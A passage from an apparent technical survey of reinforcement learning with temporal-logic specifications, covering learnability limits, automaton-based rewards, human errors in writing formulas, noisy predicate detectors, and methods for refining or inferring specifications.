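Suppose that $a_1$ never slips and $a_2$ slips with probability $\epsilon$ each time. An agent that always chooses $a_1$ satisfies the formula with certainty. One that always chooses $a_2$ is still in $g$ after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. This falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so the agent satisfies the formula with probability 0, however small $\epsilon$ is. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, about 37 per cent of runs last 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 lasts 10,000.

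To choose correctly, the agent has to find out which action slips. The probability that it sees no slip in $N$ trials of $a_2$ is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, so it needs about $4.6/\epsilon$ trials for a 99 per cent chance of seeing one. That is roughly 4,600 trials if $\epsilon = 0.001$. If $\epsilon$ is instead 0.0001, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of seeing no slip in 4,600 trials. No fixed number of trials is enough for every $\epsilon > 0$.

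A discounted reward of 1 for each step in $g$ avoids the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the two actions have returns of 100 and 99.0, so an agent that confuses them loses about one per cent of the return. Under the formula, the same mistake reduces the probability of success from 1 to 0.

### Why no algorithm can do better

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, which require something to always hold. Their proof compares two environments that look the same during training.

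In each of two environments, a robot can hover where it is or move once to a second place and hover there permanently. In the first environment, the starting place is safe, but the robot has a small chance of slipping at every step in the second place. In the second environment, the second place is safe and the starting place carries that risk. No policy is close to optimal in both environments, because each place is eventually fatal in one of them.

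Alur and colleagues' version of the guarantee limits how many bad policies the algorithm may output during training. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most 1,000 of them with probability 0.9, and the slip chance is 0.00005. In either environment, the first 2,001 steps then pass without a slip about 90 per cent of the time, and without a slip the algorithm receives the same data in both. Since the guarantee might fail or a slip might occur, at least 1,001 of the first 2,001 policies must be good for the first environment with probability at least 0.8. The same must be true for the second environment. But no policy is good for both, so the two outcomes can't occur together, and their probabilities can't add up to 1.6. The algorithm therefore can't meet its guarantee in both environments.

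Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a formula in linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some number $H$ the first $H$ steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "In A now and at the next step" is finitary, with $H = 2$. "Eventually A" and "always not O" are not, because no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide them.

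Their main example is "eventually $h$". An agent waits in a state $g$. In one environment, action $a_1$ moves it to $h$ with probability $p$ and $a_2$ moves it to a dead end with probability $p$. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. The right action always succeeds in the end, but an agent that has never left $g$ can only guess which one is right, and in at least one of the environments it guesses wrong half the time or more. It fails to leave $g$ in $N$ trials with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. If $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$ must be at most $\delta$, which gives

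$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,600 trials for $p = 0.001$ and 161,000 for $p = 0.00001$. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

The same argument works for any formula that isn't finitary, because every such formula allows a loop that gives one verdict if the agent repeats it forever, but that the agent can leave after any finite number of repetitions to get the opposite verdict. Yang and colleagues build their pair of environments around this loop, where the probability of exiting is unknown. The bound applies even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

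They also tested several published algorithms on the example, with five values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. For the algorithm whose results they show in most detail, the number of samples needed for a 0.9 chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell, and they report the same pattern for the others. A designer who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell when to stop training.

### The running task with and without a deadline

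The 40-step flight task is finitary, since by step 40 the quadcopter either has or has not reached A and then B without entering O. A PAC algorithm exists for this task on a grid with finitely many cells. Rare slips no longer matter much. If the learner overlooks a slip chance of 0.0001 per step, the probability of failure is at most 0.4 percentage points higher than expected.

The deadline enlarges the state space, because the agent must know how many steps are left. On the grid of 100 cells, a 40-step clock raises the number of unfinished augmented states from 200 to 8,000. Time limits are also tedious to write in plain linear temporal logic, where "in A for 100 steps" needs a hundred terms. Yang and colleagues point to languages such as SPECTRL as a more compact way to write finitary tasks.

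Without a deadline, "A, then B, never O" is no longer finitary. In a version of Yang and colleagues' example, the robot can wait at either of two places after visiting A. At one, the wind eventually opens a safe way to B, and at the other it eventually blows the robot into the building. If neither has happened during training, the robot has no basis for choosing between the two places.

The deadline hardly restricts this quadcopter, because its battery runs out anyway. A robot that recharges itself and patrols a building for years has no natural deadline, and its task may have no last step.

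### Tasks that never end

"Visit A and B again and again, and never enter O" has the formula

$$\text{always eventually } A \;\wedge\; \text{always eventually } B \;\wedge\; \text{always}\,\neg O.$$

No finite run can satisfy it, because the robot might stop after any number of laps. The automaton therefore can't have a final state that means "done". Instead, some of its states are accepting, and a run succeeds if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Such a machine is called a Büchi automaton. For the patrol it could look like this:

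| Memory state | In open air | In A | In B | In O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking A | seeking A | seeking B | seeking A | failed |
| Seeking B | seeking B | seeking B | lap complete | failed |
| Lap complete (accepting) | seeking A | seeking B | seeking A | failed |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Some formulas require a guess about the future. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express "eventually always in A", because the past alone doesn't determine whether the robot has entered A for the last time. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton gives the agent an extra action for declaring that it has. After the declaration, the automaton is deterministic, and the run fails if the robot ever leaves A.

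Turning such an automaton into rewards has proved difficult. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) credit Sadigh and colleagues with the first attempt, in 2014, for agents that don't build a model of their environment. That method used Rabin automata, which require a run to visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Hahn and colleagues later found cases where its rewards led to the wrong policy.

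The obvious reward for a Büchi automaton is a fixed amount for each visit to an accepting state, but this can also fail under discounting. Suppose a safe lap takes 20 steps, while a short cut takes 10 but ends in a crash once in 20 laps. With a reward of 1 per lap and $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route has a return of 4.5 and the short cut has a return of 6.1. The agent therefore takes the short cut, although it is certain to crash eventually if it keeps doing so.

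*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) replaces the endless task with one of reaching a target. In effect, the program tosses a weighted coin after each lap, which ends the run as a success with probability $1-\zeta$ and lets it continue with probability $\zeta$. A robot that completes laps forever is certain to succeed eventually, while one that crashes after a few laps probably won't succeed if $\zeta$ is close to 1.

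How close it has to be depends on the environment. Suppose that the safe patrol now carries a one-in-ten risk of a crash at take-off but no risk afterwards, so that its satisfaction probability is 0.9. The coin toss also gives it a value of 0.9, whatever $\zeta$ is. The short cut has a crash chance of $c$ on every lap, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Its value under the coin toss is

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-\zeta)}{1-(1-c)\,\zeta}.$$

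| Crash chance per lap | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The agent wrongly takes the shortcut wherever the value is above 0.9. A setting of 0.99 is high enough if the shortcut fails once in 100 laps but too low if it fails once in 1,000.

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that, with the coin toss, each environment has a threshold $\zeta_0$ below 1 such that whenever $\zeta$ is at least $\zeta_0$, a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The paper also describes a version that gives a reward of 1 for each lap until the coin ends the run. The expected total is the chance of success divided by $1-\zeta$, so the ranking of policies stays the same while the agent receives rewards more often. If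 some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any $\zeta$ gives the right optimum.

Even then the policy has to be exactly optimal. At $\zeta = 0.99$, a short cut that fails once in 100,000 laps has a value of 0.999, compared with 1 for a perfectly safe patrol, yet its satisfaction probability is 0. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation in a broad class of translations into discounted rewards can ensure that a policy with nearly the highest reward also has nearly the highest satisfaction probability.

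A third method, from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic, uses two discount factors. In accepting states, the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_1$. In all other states, the reward is zero and the discount factor is $\gamma_2$, which is closer to 1. The expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as both discount factors approach 1.

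With $\gamma_1 = 0.99$, a perfectly safe patrol that visits one accepting state in each 20-step lap has a return, counted from the end of a lap, of 0.84 if $\gamma_2 = 0.9999$ and 0.98 if $\gamma_2 = 0.99999$. Longer laps lower the return further, so the agent still has some reason to prefer a faster and riskier patrol. As with $\zeta$, some setting is high enough in each environment, but finding it requires knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues say that in practice people choose a large default value for $\zeta$.

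Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, make the rewards less sparse. Their automaton has several sets of accepting states, such as one for A and one for B, and records which sets the robot has visited. The robot earns a reward for reaching a set it hasn't visited for a while, so it can't keep collecting rewards by staying at A. This method, too, is correct only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

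In 2021, Alur and colleagues said it was an open problem whether any step-by-step translation of this kind could work without such a setting. They also did not know whether any algorithm converges to an optimal policy for every formula, even with unlimited training time.

### Averaging over time instead of discounting

Discounting is a problem because it makes early steps count for more than late ones. An agent can instead maximise its long-run average reward per step, which does not depend on any finite stretch of the run.

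Long-run average reward can express simple formulas exactly. For "eventually B", a reward machine gives a reward of 0 until the robot reaches B and 1 at every step after that. The long-run average is then 1 for every run that reaches B, however late, and 0 for every other run, so its expected value is the probability of satisfying the formula. For "always not O", the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues use machines like these to show that average rewards can represent both kinds of formula in every environment.

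The exactness does not extend to the goal "visit A again and again". Suppose the reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in A. A robot that is certain to visit A once every 100 steps has an average reward of 0.01 per step. A second robot stays in A permanently in half its runs and never gets there in the others, so its average is 0.5. The first robot is better at the task but has the lower average. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine built from the formula alone avoids this problem in every environment, because the visits can always be further apart than a finite memory can track. Their proof leaves open whether a machine built for a known set of states and actions could succeed.

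Average rewards also have no PAC learning guarantee. They can express "always not O" exactly, so a PAC algorithm for average rewards would also be one for safety formulas, and none exists. Some versions of Q-learning still converge for average rewards under extra assumptions about the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average rewards to continuing tasks, which it describes with Büchi automata.

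### Temporal operators that expire

Littman and colleagues changed the logic instead. In their geometric linear temporal logic, each temporal operator applies only within a time window that has a fixed chance $\mu$ of closing at each step. "Always $g$" means that $g$ holds until the window closes, and "eventually B" means that the robot reaches B before the window closes.

In the two-action example, let the agent take a step, slipping with probability $\epsilon$. If it is still in $g$, the window closes with probability $\mu$ and the agent has succeeded. Otherwise, it faces the same situation again. Its satisfaction probability $P$ therefore obeys

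$$P = (1-\epsilon)\,\bigl[\mu + (1-\mu)P\bigr], \quad\text{so}\quad P = \frac{\mu(1-\epsilon)}{\mu + \epsilon - \mu\epsilon}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $P$ is about 0.91, whereas under ordinary "always" it would be 0. Littman and colleagues use the simpler formula $\mu/(\mu+\epsilon)$, which leaves out the chance of a slip and a closing window in the same step but also gives 0.91. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, $P$ is 0.99, and it rises smoothly to 1 as $\epsilon$ falls to 0. An agent that mistakes a slip chance of 0.001 for zero now overestimates $P$ by about 0.01.

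Because the random window has the same chance of closing at every step, the agent also doesn't have to track how long it has been open. The automaton only has to record events such as the visit to A. A hard 40-step deadline, by contrast, requires a step counter, which multiplies the number of augmented states by 40.

Yang and colleagues (2023) explain why this kind of change restores the guarantee. An objective assigns a value to each run, and they prove that it is PAC-learnable if, for any chosen tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can't change the value by more than that tolerance. For "always $g$" with $\mu = 0.1$, a tolerance of 0.01 requires 44 steps, because the probability that the window stays open longer is below one per cent. Ordinary "always $g$" doesn't meet this condition, since a violation of $g$ can change its value from 1 to 0 however late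 it occurs.

The condition also covers discounted reward machines and the method with two discount factors, as long as the designer fixes the settings. The guarantee then applies to the modified objective, not the original formula. The result doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the algorithm in the proof treats every possible history as a separate state. With 100 cells and four actions, there are $400^{44}$ histories of 44 steps.

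Another difficulty with giving each operator its own expiry chance is that policies may then need infinite memory, according to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), which studies a related discounted logic. This is probably because parts of a formula with different discounts change in relative importance over time, so the agent would have to keep track of the time indefinitely. The paper avoids the problem by using a single discount factor for all operators.

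### The preference for fast routes returns

For "eventually B", an expiry chance of 0.01 has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. In an earlier example, that discount factor made the quadcopter choose a 20-step route that succeeds in 90 per cent of flights over a 36-step route that succeeds in 95 per cent. Geometric logic with this expiry chance therefore leads to the same choice, whereas under ordinary "eventually" the longer route would be better because it succeeds more often.

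The designer can correct this with a smaller expiry chance. The longer route wins if

$$0.95\,(1-\mu)^{36} > 0.90\,(1-\mu)^{20},$$

which requires $\mu$ to be below about 0.0034. If the safer route were 200 steps longer instead of 16, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.00027. As with the penalty for O, the right value depends on the map.

Making $\mu$ smaller also makes learning harder. A slip chance of 0.001 lowers the value of "always $g$" from 1 to 0.99 when $\mu = 0.1$, but to 0.23 when $\mu = 0.0003$, so the agent has to estimate slip chances far more accurately with the smaller $\mu$. The designer chooses $\mu$ to balance closeness to the original formula against the amount of data the agent needs.

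Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids the first half of this problem, even one that can depend on the entire history. For any reward function and discount factor meant to express "eventually B", they construct an environment where the agent prefers the wrong policy. The sure route to B is so slow that discounting reduces its reward to almost zero, and the agent also has a fast route that fails slightly more often.

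With a hard deadline of 40 steps, the quadcopter correctly takes the route that succeeds in 95 per cent of flights, because both routes fit within the limit. But a limit that is too short can rule out every good policy, as in the earlier example of the robot with the beer, and a longer limit requires more training.

### Extra knowledge of the environment

The impossibility proofs depend on letting the chance of a slip be arbitrarily small. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 299 trials without a slip are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an action never slips. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that has a PAC guarantee under this kind of assumption. Another way to get a guarantee is to tell the agent which transitions are possible, so that it only has to learn their probabilities. In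 the two-action example, the agent would then know without trying $a_1$ that it can't slip.

Whether a designer knows the smallest transition probability depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, someone wrote the probabilities and can look it up. For a real quadcopter in gusty wind, there is no obvious minimum. An algorithm can still give bounds on its policy's performance after a fixed amount of training. Ashok and colleagues (2019) do this for "eventually" formulas, but in the worst case these bounds are only 0 and 1 for the probability of satisfying the formula.

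Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms often work well in practice. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible, and that a better theory would account for it. The proofs show only that every algorithm fails in some environments.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) describes an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The agent starts with a belief about these probabilities and updates it by counting the transitions it observes. It plans by simulating possible futures from the current state, memory state and belief, and abandons any simulated future in which the automaton can no longer accept the run. In the experiments, this agent satisfied formulas more often and learned from fewer samples than standard methods that don't build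 a model. A cautious version also used its model to reduce violations during training.

A starting belief is a form of extra knowledge, and its effect on an endless task can be surprising. Suppose that the agent initially considers every slip chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then sees an action succeed $n$ times in a row. By its own belief, the action will succeed in the next $T$ trials with probability

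$$\frac{n+1}{n+T+1}.$$

After 1,000 successes, the agent's probability that the next 40 steps will all succeed is 0.96. The probability for the next $T$ steps falls to 0 as $T$ grows, so no number of successes will lead the agent to believe that the action can satisfy "always $g$", unless its prior gives some probability to the slip chance being exactly zero.

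## Who writes the formula and what its terms refer to

All the methods so far start from a formula that someone has already written. If that person misunderstood an operator, or if "in A" can be true before the robot has taken its photograph, an agent can satisfy the formula in every run and still fail the task. Papers on temporal logic often claim that its formulas are easy to understand. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found none that had tested them on anyone but the authors.

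### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a roboticist introduced temporal logic in a talk with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course made up questions and answered each other's. The researchers used the most revealing questions in the later rounds, mostly with formulas about a panel of red, green and blue lights. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. The table gives the percentage of wrong translations:

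| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers who knew some temporal logic | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24 | 47 |

Designers have to translate English into formulas, the task on which people made the most mistakes. Each researcher wrote only two formulas, so the figure for researchers is based on 58 answers. Some of the errors in the first row came from unclear questions, as 18 of the wrong formulas fitted another reasonable reading of the English.

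People often misread "until". "Red until green" requires the green light to come on at some step, with the red light on at every step before that. Many participants thought it meant that red stays on unless green comes on, which would also be true if red stayed on forever and green never came on. Half of the 57 students showed this misconception, as did nine of the 11 who explained their reasoning and two of the researchers.

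The same mistake can make a task impossible. Suppose a designer wants the quadcopter to stay out of a yard unless the owner opens the gate, and writes "not in the yard until the gate is open". This formula also requires the gate to open. If the owner leaves it shut, every run fails, even if the quadcopter stays out of the yard.

When writing formulas, participants most often left out an "always". Without a temporal operator, a predicate applies only to the first step. If the quadcopter's designer writes "not O" instead of "always not O", the quadcopter meets the requirement by taking off outside the building. It can then fly through the building on the way home, and the run still counts as a success.

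Checking a finished formula is a different skill, because the designer has to consider every run that could satisfy it. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 cases, each of which paired a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag with a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

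On average, participants gave the right answer 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that met them would win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A designer could likewise approve "A, then B" after picturing a flight round the building, though the formula also allows a flight through it.

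Spelling out the symbols in English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The task was new to everyone and most participants had no training in logic, so the 45 per cent figure does not estimate how well professional engineers would do.

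None of the three studies asked people to state the same task in both ways, so these results don't show that formulas are harder to get right than rewards. In the food-and-water experiment described earlier, 53 per cent of the final reward functions failed to encode the task, but the participants and tasks differed from those in the other studies. Mistakes are easier to find in formulas, because a program can immediately check whether any run passes. A fault in a reward function may appear only once someone has worked out the best policy.

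### When the robot can satisfy "in A" without a photograph

The quadcopter's owner wants a photograph, say of a roof at A. The formula has the goals in the right order, but it only requires the quadcopter to be in A. The "reach" predicate is true within one unit of (5, 10) in each direction, so a quadcopter at (5, 9.1) is in A. It can turn round there with its camera off, fly home and satisfy the formula. If the rewards are discounted, the agent has a reason to do this, because it makes the flight shorter.

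A predicate for "the camera has taken a picture" would not be enough, since the robot could photograph the ground. The designer might therefore use an image classifier that reports whether the roof is in the picture, and change the task to "roof in picture, then B, never O". Suppose that the classifier wrongly reports the roof in 4 per cent of pictures taken at B. A robot that stays at B and takes a picture at each of its 40 steps gets at least one false report with probability

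$$1 - 0.96^{40} \approx 0.80.$$

The agent is already at B, so the run counts as complete. If a real flight succeeds 70 per cent of the time, it does better by never taking off. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the probability of a false report falls to 0.55, and the real flight becomes the better choice.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If the classifier always mistakes the neighbour's shed for the roof, the robot can learn to photograph the shed and pass every time. A designer who notices this loophole can close it by requiring the robot to be in A when it takes the picture. Checking the recorded runs against the formula won't reveal the loophole, because the check uses the same classifier.

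### Detectors that make mistakes

Error rates of a few per cent are realistic, and some are much higher. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to decide which predicates were true. In one of their environments, a simulated robot arm handles a cube, a drawer and a window. They compared the model's answers with the simulator's own record:

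| Predicate | Images in which it is true (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| Window unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 |
| Drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 |
| Window open | 36.1 | 59.0 |

For the last predicate, the model was less accurate than a detector that always output "not open", which would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

A wrong answer can move a reward machine into the wrong memory state, where it may stay for the rest of the run. Parac and colleagues' system therefore keeps a probability for each memory state. Suppose a detector reports "in A" 90 per cent of the time when the quadcopter is there and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the robot had a 10 per cent chance of being in A before the report, its chance afterwards is

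$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

The system then assigns a 67 per cent probability to the robot having visited A, and the reward depends on how much this probability has changed. The system also uses facts about the environment. For example, a locked drawer can't be opened, so the system gives little weight to a report of "drawer open" if the drawer is still locked.

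For opening the drawer and the window, this method raised the success rate from 59 to 98 per cent, the same as with perfect labels. For closing and locking both, it raised the rate from 16 to 53 per cent, compared with 97 per cent with perfect labels. To use the method, the designer must know how often the detector is wrong about each predicate. Parac and colleagues measured this on runs with known labels, so somebody still has to label part of the data.

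### Predicates written in logic

When the data are numbers and records rather than images, the designer can put the test itself into the formula. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that researchers usually hide the meaning of a predicate in a separate piece of code, which is prone to errors and hard to reuse. Their own example is a warehouse robot that has to find a particular box. Instead of a bare predicate "at the box", the formula contains the condition

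$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10.$$

The robot must be within a distance $r$ of the box's position $(x_o, y_o)$, and the box must have the right identification number and weigh less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to program a test for each one. To send the robot to another box, the designer only changes the constants.

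In the full version of this logic, no algorithm can answer certain questions for every formula, so Olivieri and colleagues use a restricted version that a program can still turn into a finite automaton. The formula's visible structure also helps with sparse rewards. Their learning algorithm builds on hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed run as a successful attempt at whatever goal it reached. In experiments on continuous control, they found this essential for tasks with complex goals.

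A test written in the formula is easier to inspect but can still be wrong. If someone has put the label H123 on the wrong box, the robot will deliver that box and still satisfy the formula. The method also needs variables such as weight and position, which a camera image doesn't directly provide.

### Tasks that no run can complete

Some of the formulas that Greenman and colleagues collected were contradictory. A common one was "(always red) until not red". If the red light is on at the first step, the formula requires it to stay on forever and also to go off. A program can detect a contradiction like this by building the automaton and checking whether any sequence of predicates leads to success.

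It's harder to detect a formula that makes sense but is impossible in a particular environment. Suppose the quadcopter's designer adds a safety margin of five units on every side of the building. O now runs from −1 to 11 in both directions and includes the starting point (5, 0), so every run fails at step 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. The formula is still satisfiable on other maps.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for an agent that trains on many tasks in many environments. The environments were grids of up to six rooms with keys, balls, squares and doors, and the tasks were reward machines with up to five steps. Most random pairings of a task and an environment were impossible. For example, the task might be to open a red door in an environment with no doors. Checking that the right objects exist isn't enough, because a key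 may be behind the door it opens. An agent trained on random pairings solved almost none of the problems in a large random sample.

Their method, ATLAS, chooses combinations by comparing the highest return the agent has earned on a problem with the return it currently expects. If the agent has solved a problem once but expects to succeed only three times in ten, the gap is about 0.7 and the problem is worth practising. An impossible problem has a highest return of zero, so the gap is close to zero and ATLAS gives it low priority. With this selection, agents solved far more of the sample.

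A solvable problem that the agent has never solved also has a gap close to zero, so the method can't distinguish it from an impossible one. One version of ATLAS avoids this by starting with a single room, one object and one goal, and making small changes to problems that the agent can already partly solve. It performed well on 150 hand-designed test problems.

### Refining a formula that is too coarse

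A specification can also be correct and possible to satisfy but give the agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) calls such a specification coarse. In one of its examples, a robot has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but part of that region is a trap it can't leave. A policy trained to reach the region may enter the trap, because the formula counts every point in the region as equally good.

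Their program, AutoSpec, works with SPECTRL specifications and the graph of subtasks that DiRL uses. When the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, the program collects runs from that policy and tries four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the regions. It keeps only the part of the target region that lies within the smallest convex shape around the points that successful runs reached. It also forbids the area where unsafe runs went wrong. In a test with a trap in the goal region, the success rate rose from 15 to 85 per cent, and in one with a dangerous passage it rose from 30 to 75 per cent.
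2. It adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs, which splits a long subtask into two. In a test with a long route, success rose from 20 to 90 per cent.
3. It restricts the starting region, using a flat boundary to separate the starting points of successful runs from those of failed ones. In a test where some starting points were hopeless, success rose from 40 to 80 per cent.
4. It looks for a detour through another region in the graph that already has an edge to the target. In the test of this change, the direct route never succeeded, and the detour made the task possible.

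The program keeps the first change that lifts the success rate above the threshold and retrains the policies. (The experiments used a threshold of 99 per cent, which is higher than any of the rates in the list, so the program seems to have kept partial improvements too.)

In a larger test with 100 rooms and random walls and goals, DiRL alone succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and DiRL with AutoSpec about 60 per cent. AutoSpec raised the average running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. It failed when Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with another learning algorithm, LSTS, which spreads its training over all the edges at once. The policies for some edges then never succeeded, and AutoSpec can only improve a subtask that sometimes works, because it learns from successful runs.

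Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This prevents the program from making the task easier by dropping a requirement, but also from correcting a formula that permits the wrong behaviour. It may even make a bad predicate worse. If the quadcopter usually reaches only the near edge of A, the program may shrink A to that edge, where the roof might be out of the camera's view.

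### Formulas from ordinary language

Language models can now write the formula or write the reward machine directly. Parac and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks. In one of them, the agent had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. The model, Gemma-4-31B, received descriptions of the tasks and the environment, chose the predicates, and then wrote a reward machine for each task. Over ten attempts per task, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to one that an expert had written. The other six were malformed, for example because they gave two possible next states for the same event.

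A program tested for equivalence by checking whether the two machines accepted the same shortest sequences of events, up to a length of 15. When the model received the expert's predicates and wrote a small machine for each part of the task, all 120 were correct, but only 87 were correct when it had to write each machine in one piece. Most failures were on robot-arm tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as opening a drawer and a window.

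The 95 per cent success rate is much higher than that of Greenman and colleagues' participants, but the tests were different. Parac and colleagues' descriptions were short and stated the order and the prohibitions explicitly. An instruction such as "Photograph the roof and come home safely" would require the model to infer what counts as safe. The robots in the experiments also learned from predicates and machines written by experts, so the policy results don't reflect mistakes in the generated ones.

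### Questions that tell two formulas apart

A user who can't write or check a formula may still be able to say whether a particular run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, by Roy and Huang (2026), describes a program that infers the formula from such answers. It lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the answers so far, and takes one of the shortest as its current guess. It then picks another formula, finds a run on which the two differ, and asks the user about that run. Either answer rules out at least one of them.

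For the quadcopter, the program might have to choose between the two versions of the task introduced earlier:

$$\text{eventually}\,(A \wedge \text{eventually}\, B)\;\wedge\;\text{always}\,\neg O$$

$$\neg O \;\text{until}\; (A \wedge (\neg O \;\text{until}\; B))$$

The owner could be asked whether a robot may visit A, return to B and then drift into the building. The first formula rejects this run and the second accepts it, so the owner can choose between them by answering, without knowing what "until" means.

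Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas of up to seven symbols. When it compared its chosen formula with every other remaining candidate, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 trials. It needed 16.2 answers on average when its queries could use any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they were limited to runs possible in one of four simulated environments. Both figures include an initial sample of ten runs.

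Users can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did not harm the final result when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When it used them to exclude formulas, the number of successful runs fell from 100 to 74 out of 100 with arbitrary sequences, and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in the environments.

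In these experiments, a program that never made a mistake played the user. Real users will make mistakes, and a single wrong answer permanently removes the right formula from the list. A person who judges each run correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 44 per cent chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. Roy and Huang plan to test the method with people and with unreliable answers.

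The search also grows quickly with formula size. The second quadcopter formula has seven symbols (counting "not O" as one), and searches for targets of that size took about eight seconds and generated up to 5.1 million candidates. The first formula has eight symbols, so the program would need a size limit one symbol higher. When Roy and Huang raised the limit by one, a run generated 31 million candidates and took 70 seconds.

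If the program asks only about runs that are possible in one environment, it may learn a formula that is correct only there. In one simulated taxi task, a passenger can't reach the destination without being picked up first. "Eventually deliver" and "eventually (pick up, and eventually deliver)" therefore give the same result on every possible run, so the program can't distinguish them by asking about those runs. If the passenger could walk to the destination, the two formulas would describe different tasks.

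### Goals that people recognise but can't define

The program can only test predicates it already has. If the owner wants a photograph worth framing, no combination of "in A", "in B" and "in O" will express that. The owner would have to define good light, focus and composition, although they could easily choose the better of two pictures. A natural walk is also easier to judge than to define. In the study of iterative reward design described earlier, two raters could see that high-scoring simulated robots moved unnaturally, but the reward function didn't capture this.

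For such goals, a designer can learn a reward from human preferences. People compare pairs of runs, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. A common model assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs under the fitted reward. If the returns are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first run 73 per cent of the time. The program adjusts the reward until such predictions match the choices as closely as possible, and the agent then learns from the fitted reward.

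This method doesn't require anyone to put the goal into words. It can also represent degrees of quality, such as a slightly better picture or a slightly smoother landing, which a yes/no formula can't. When quality matters most, a designer who insists on a formula may specify whatever is easy to measure, such as the robot's position, instead of what the owner wants.

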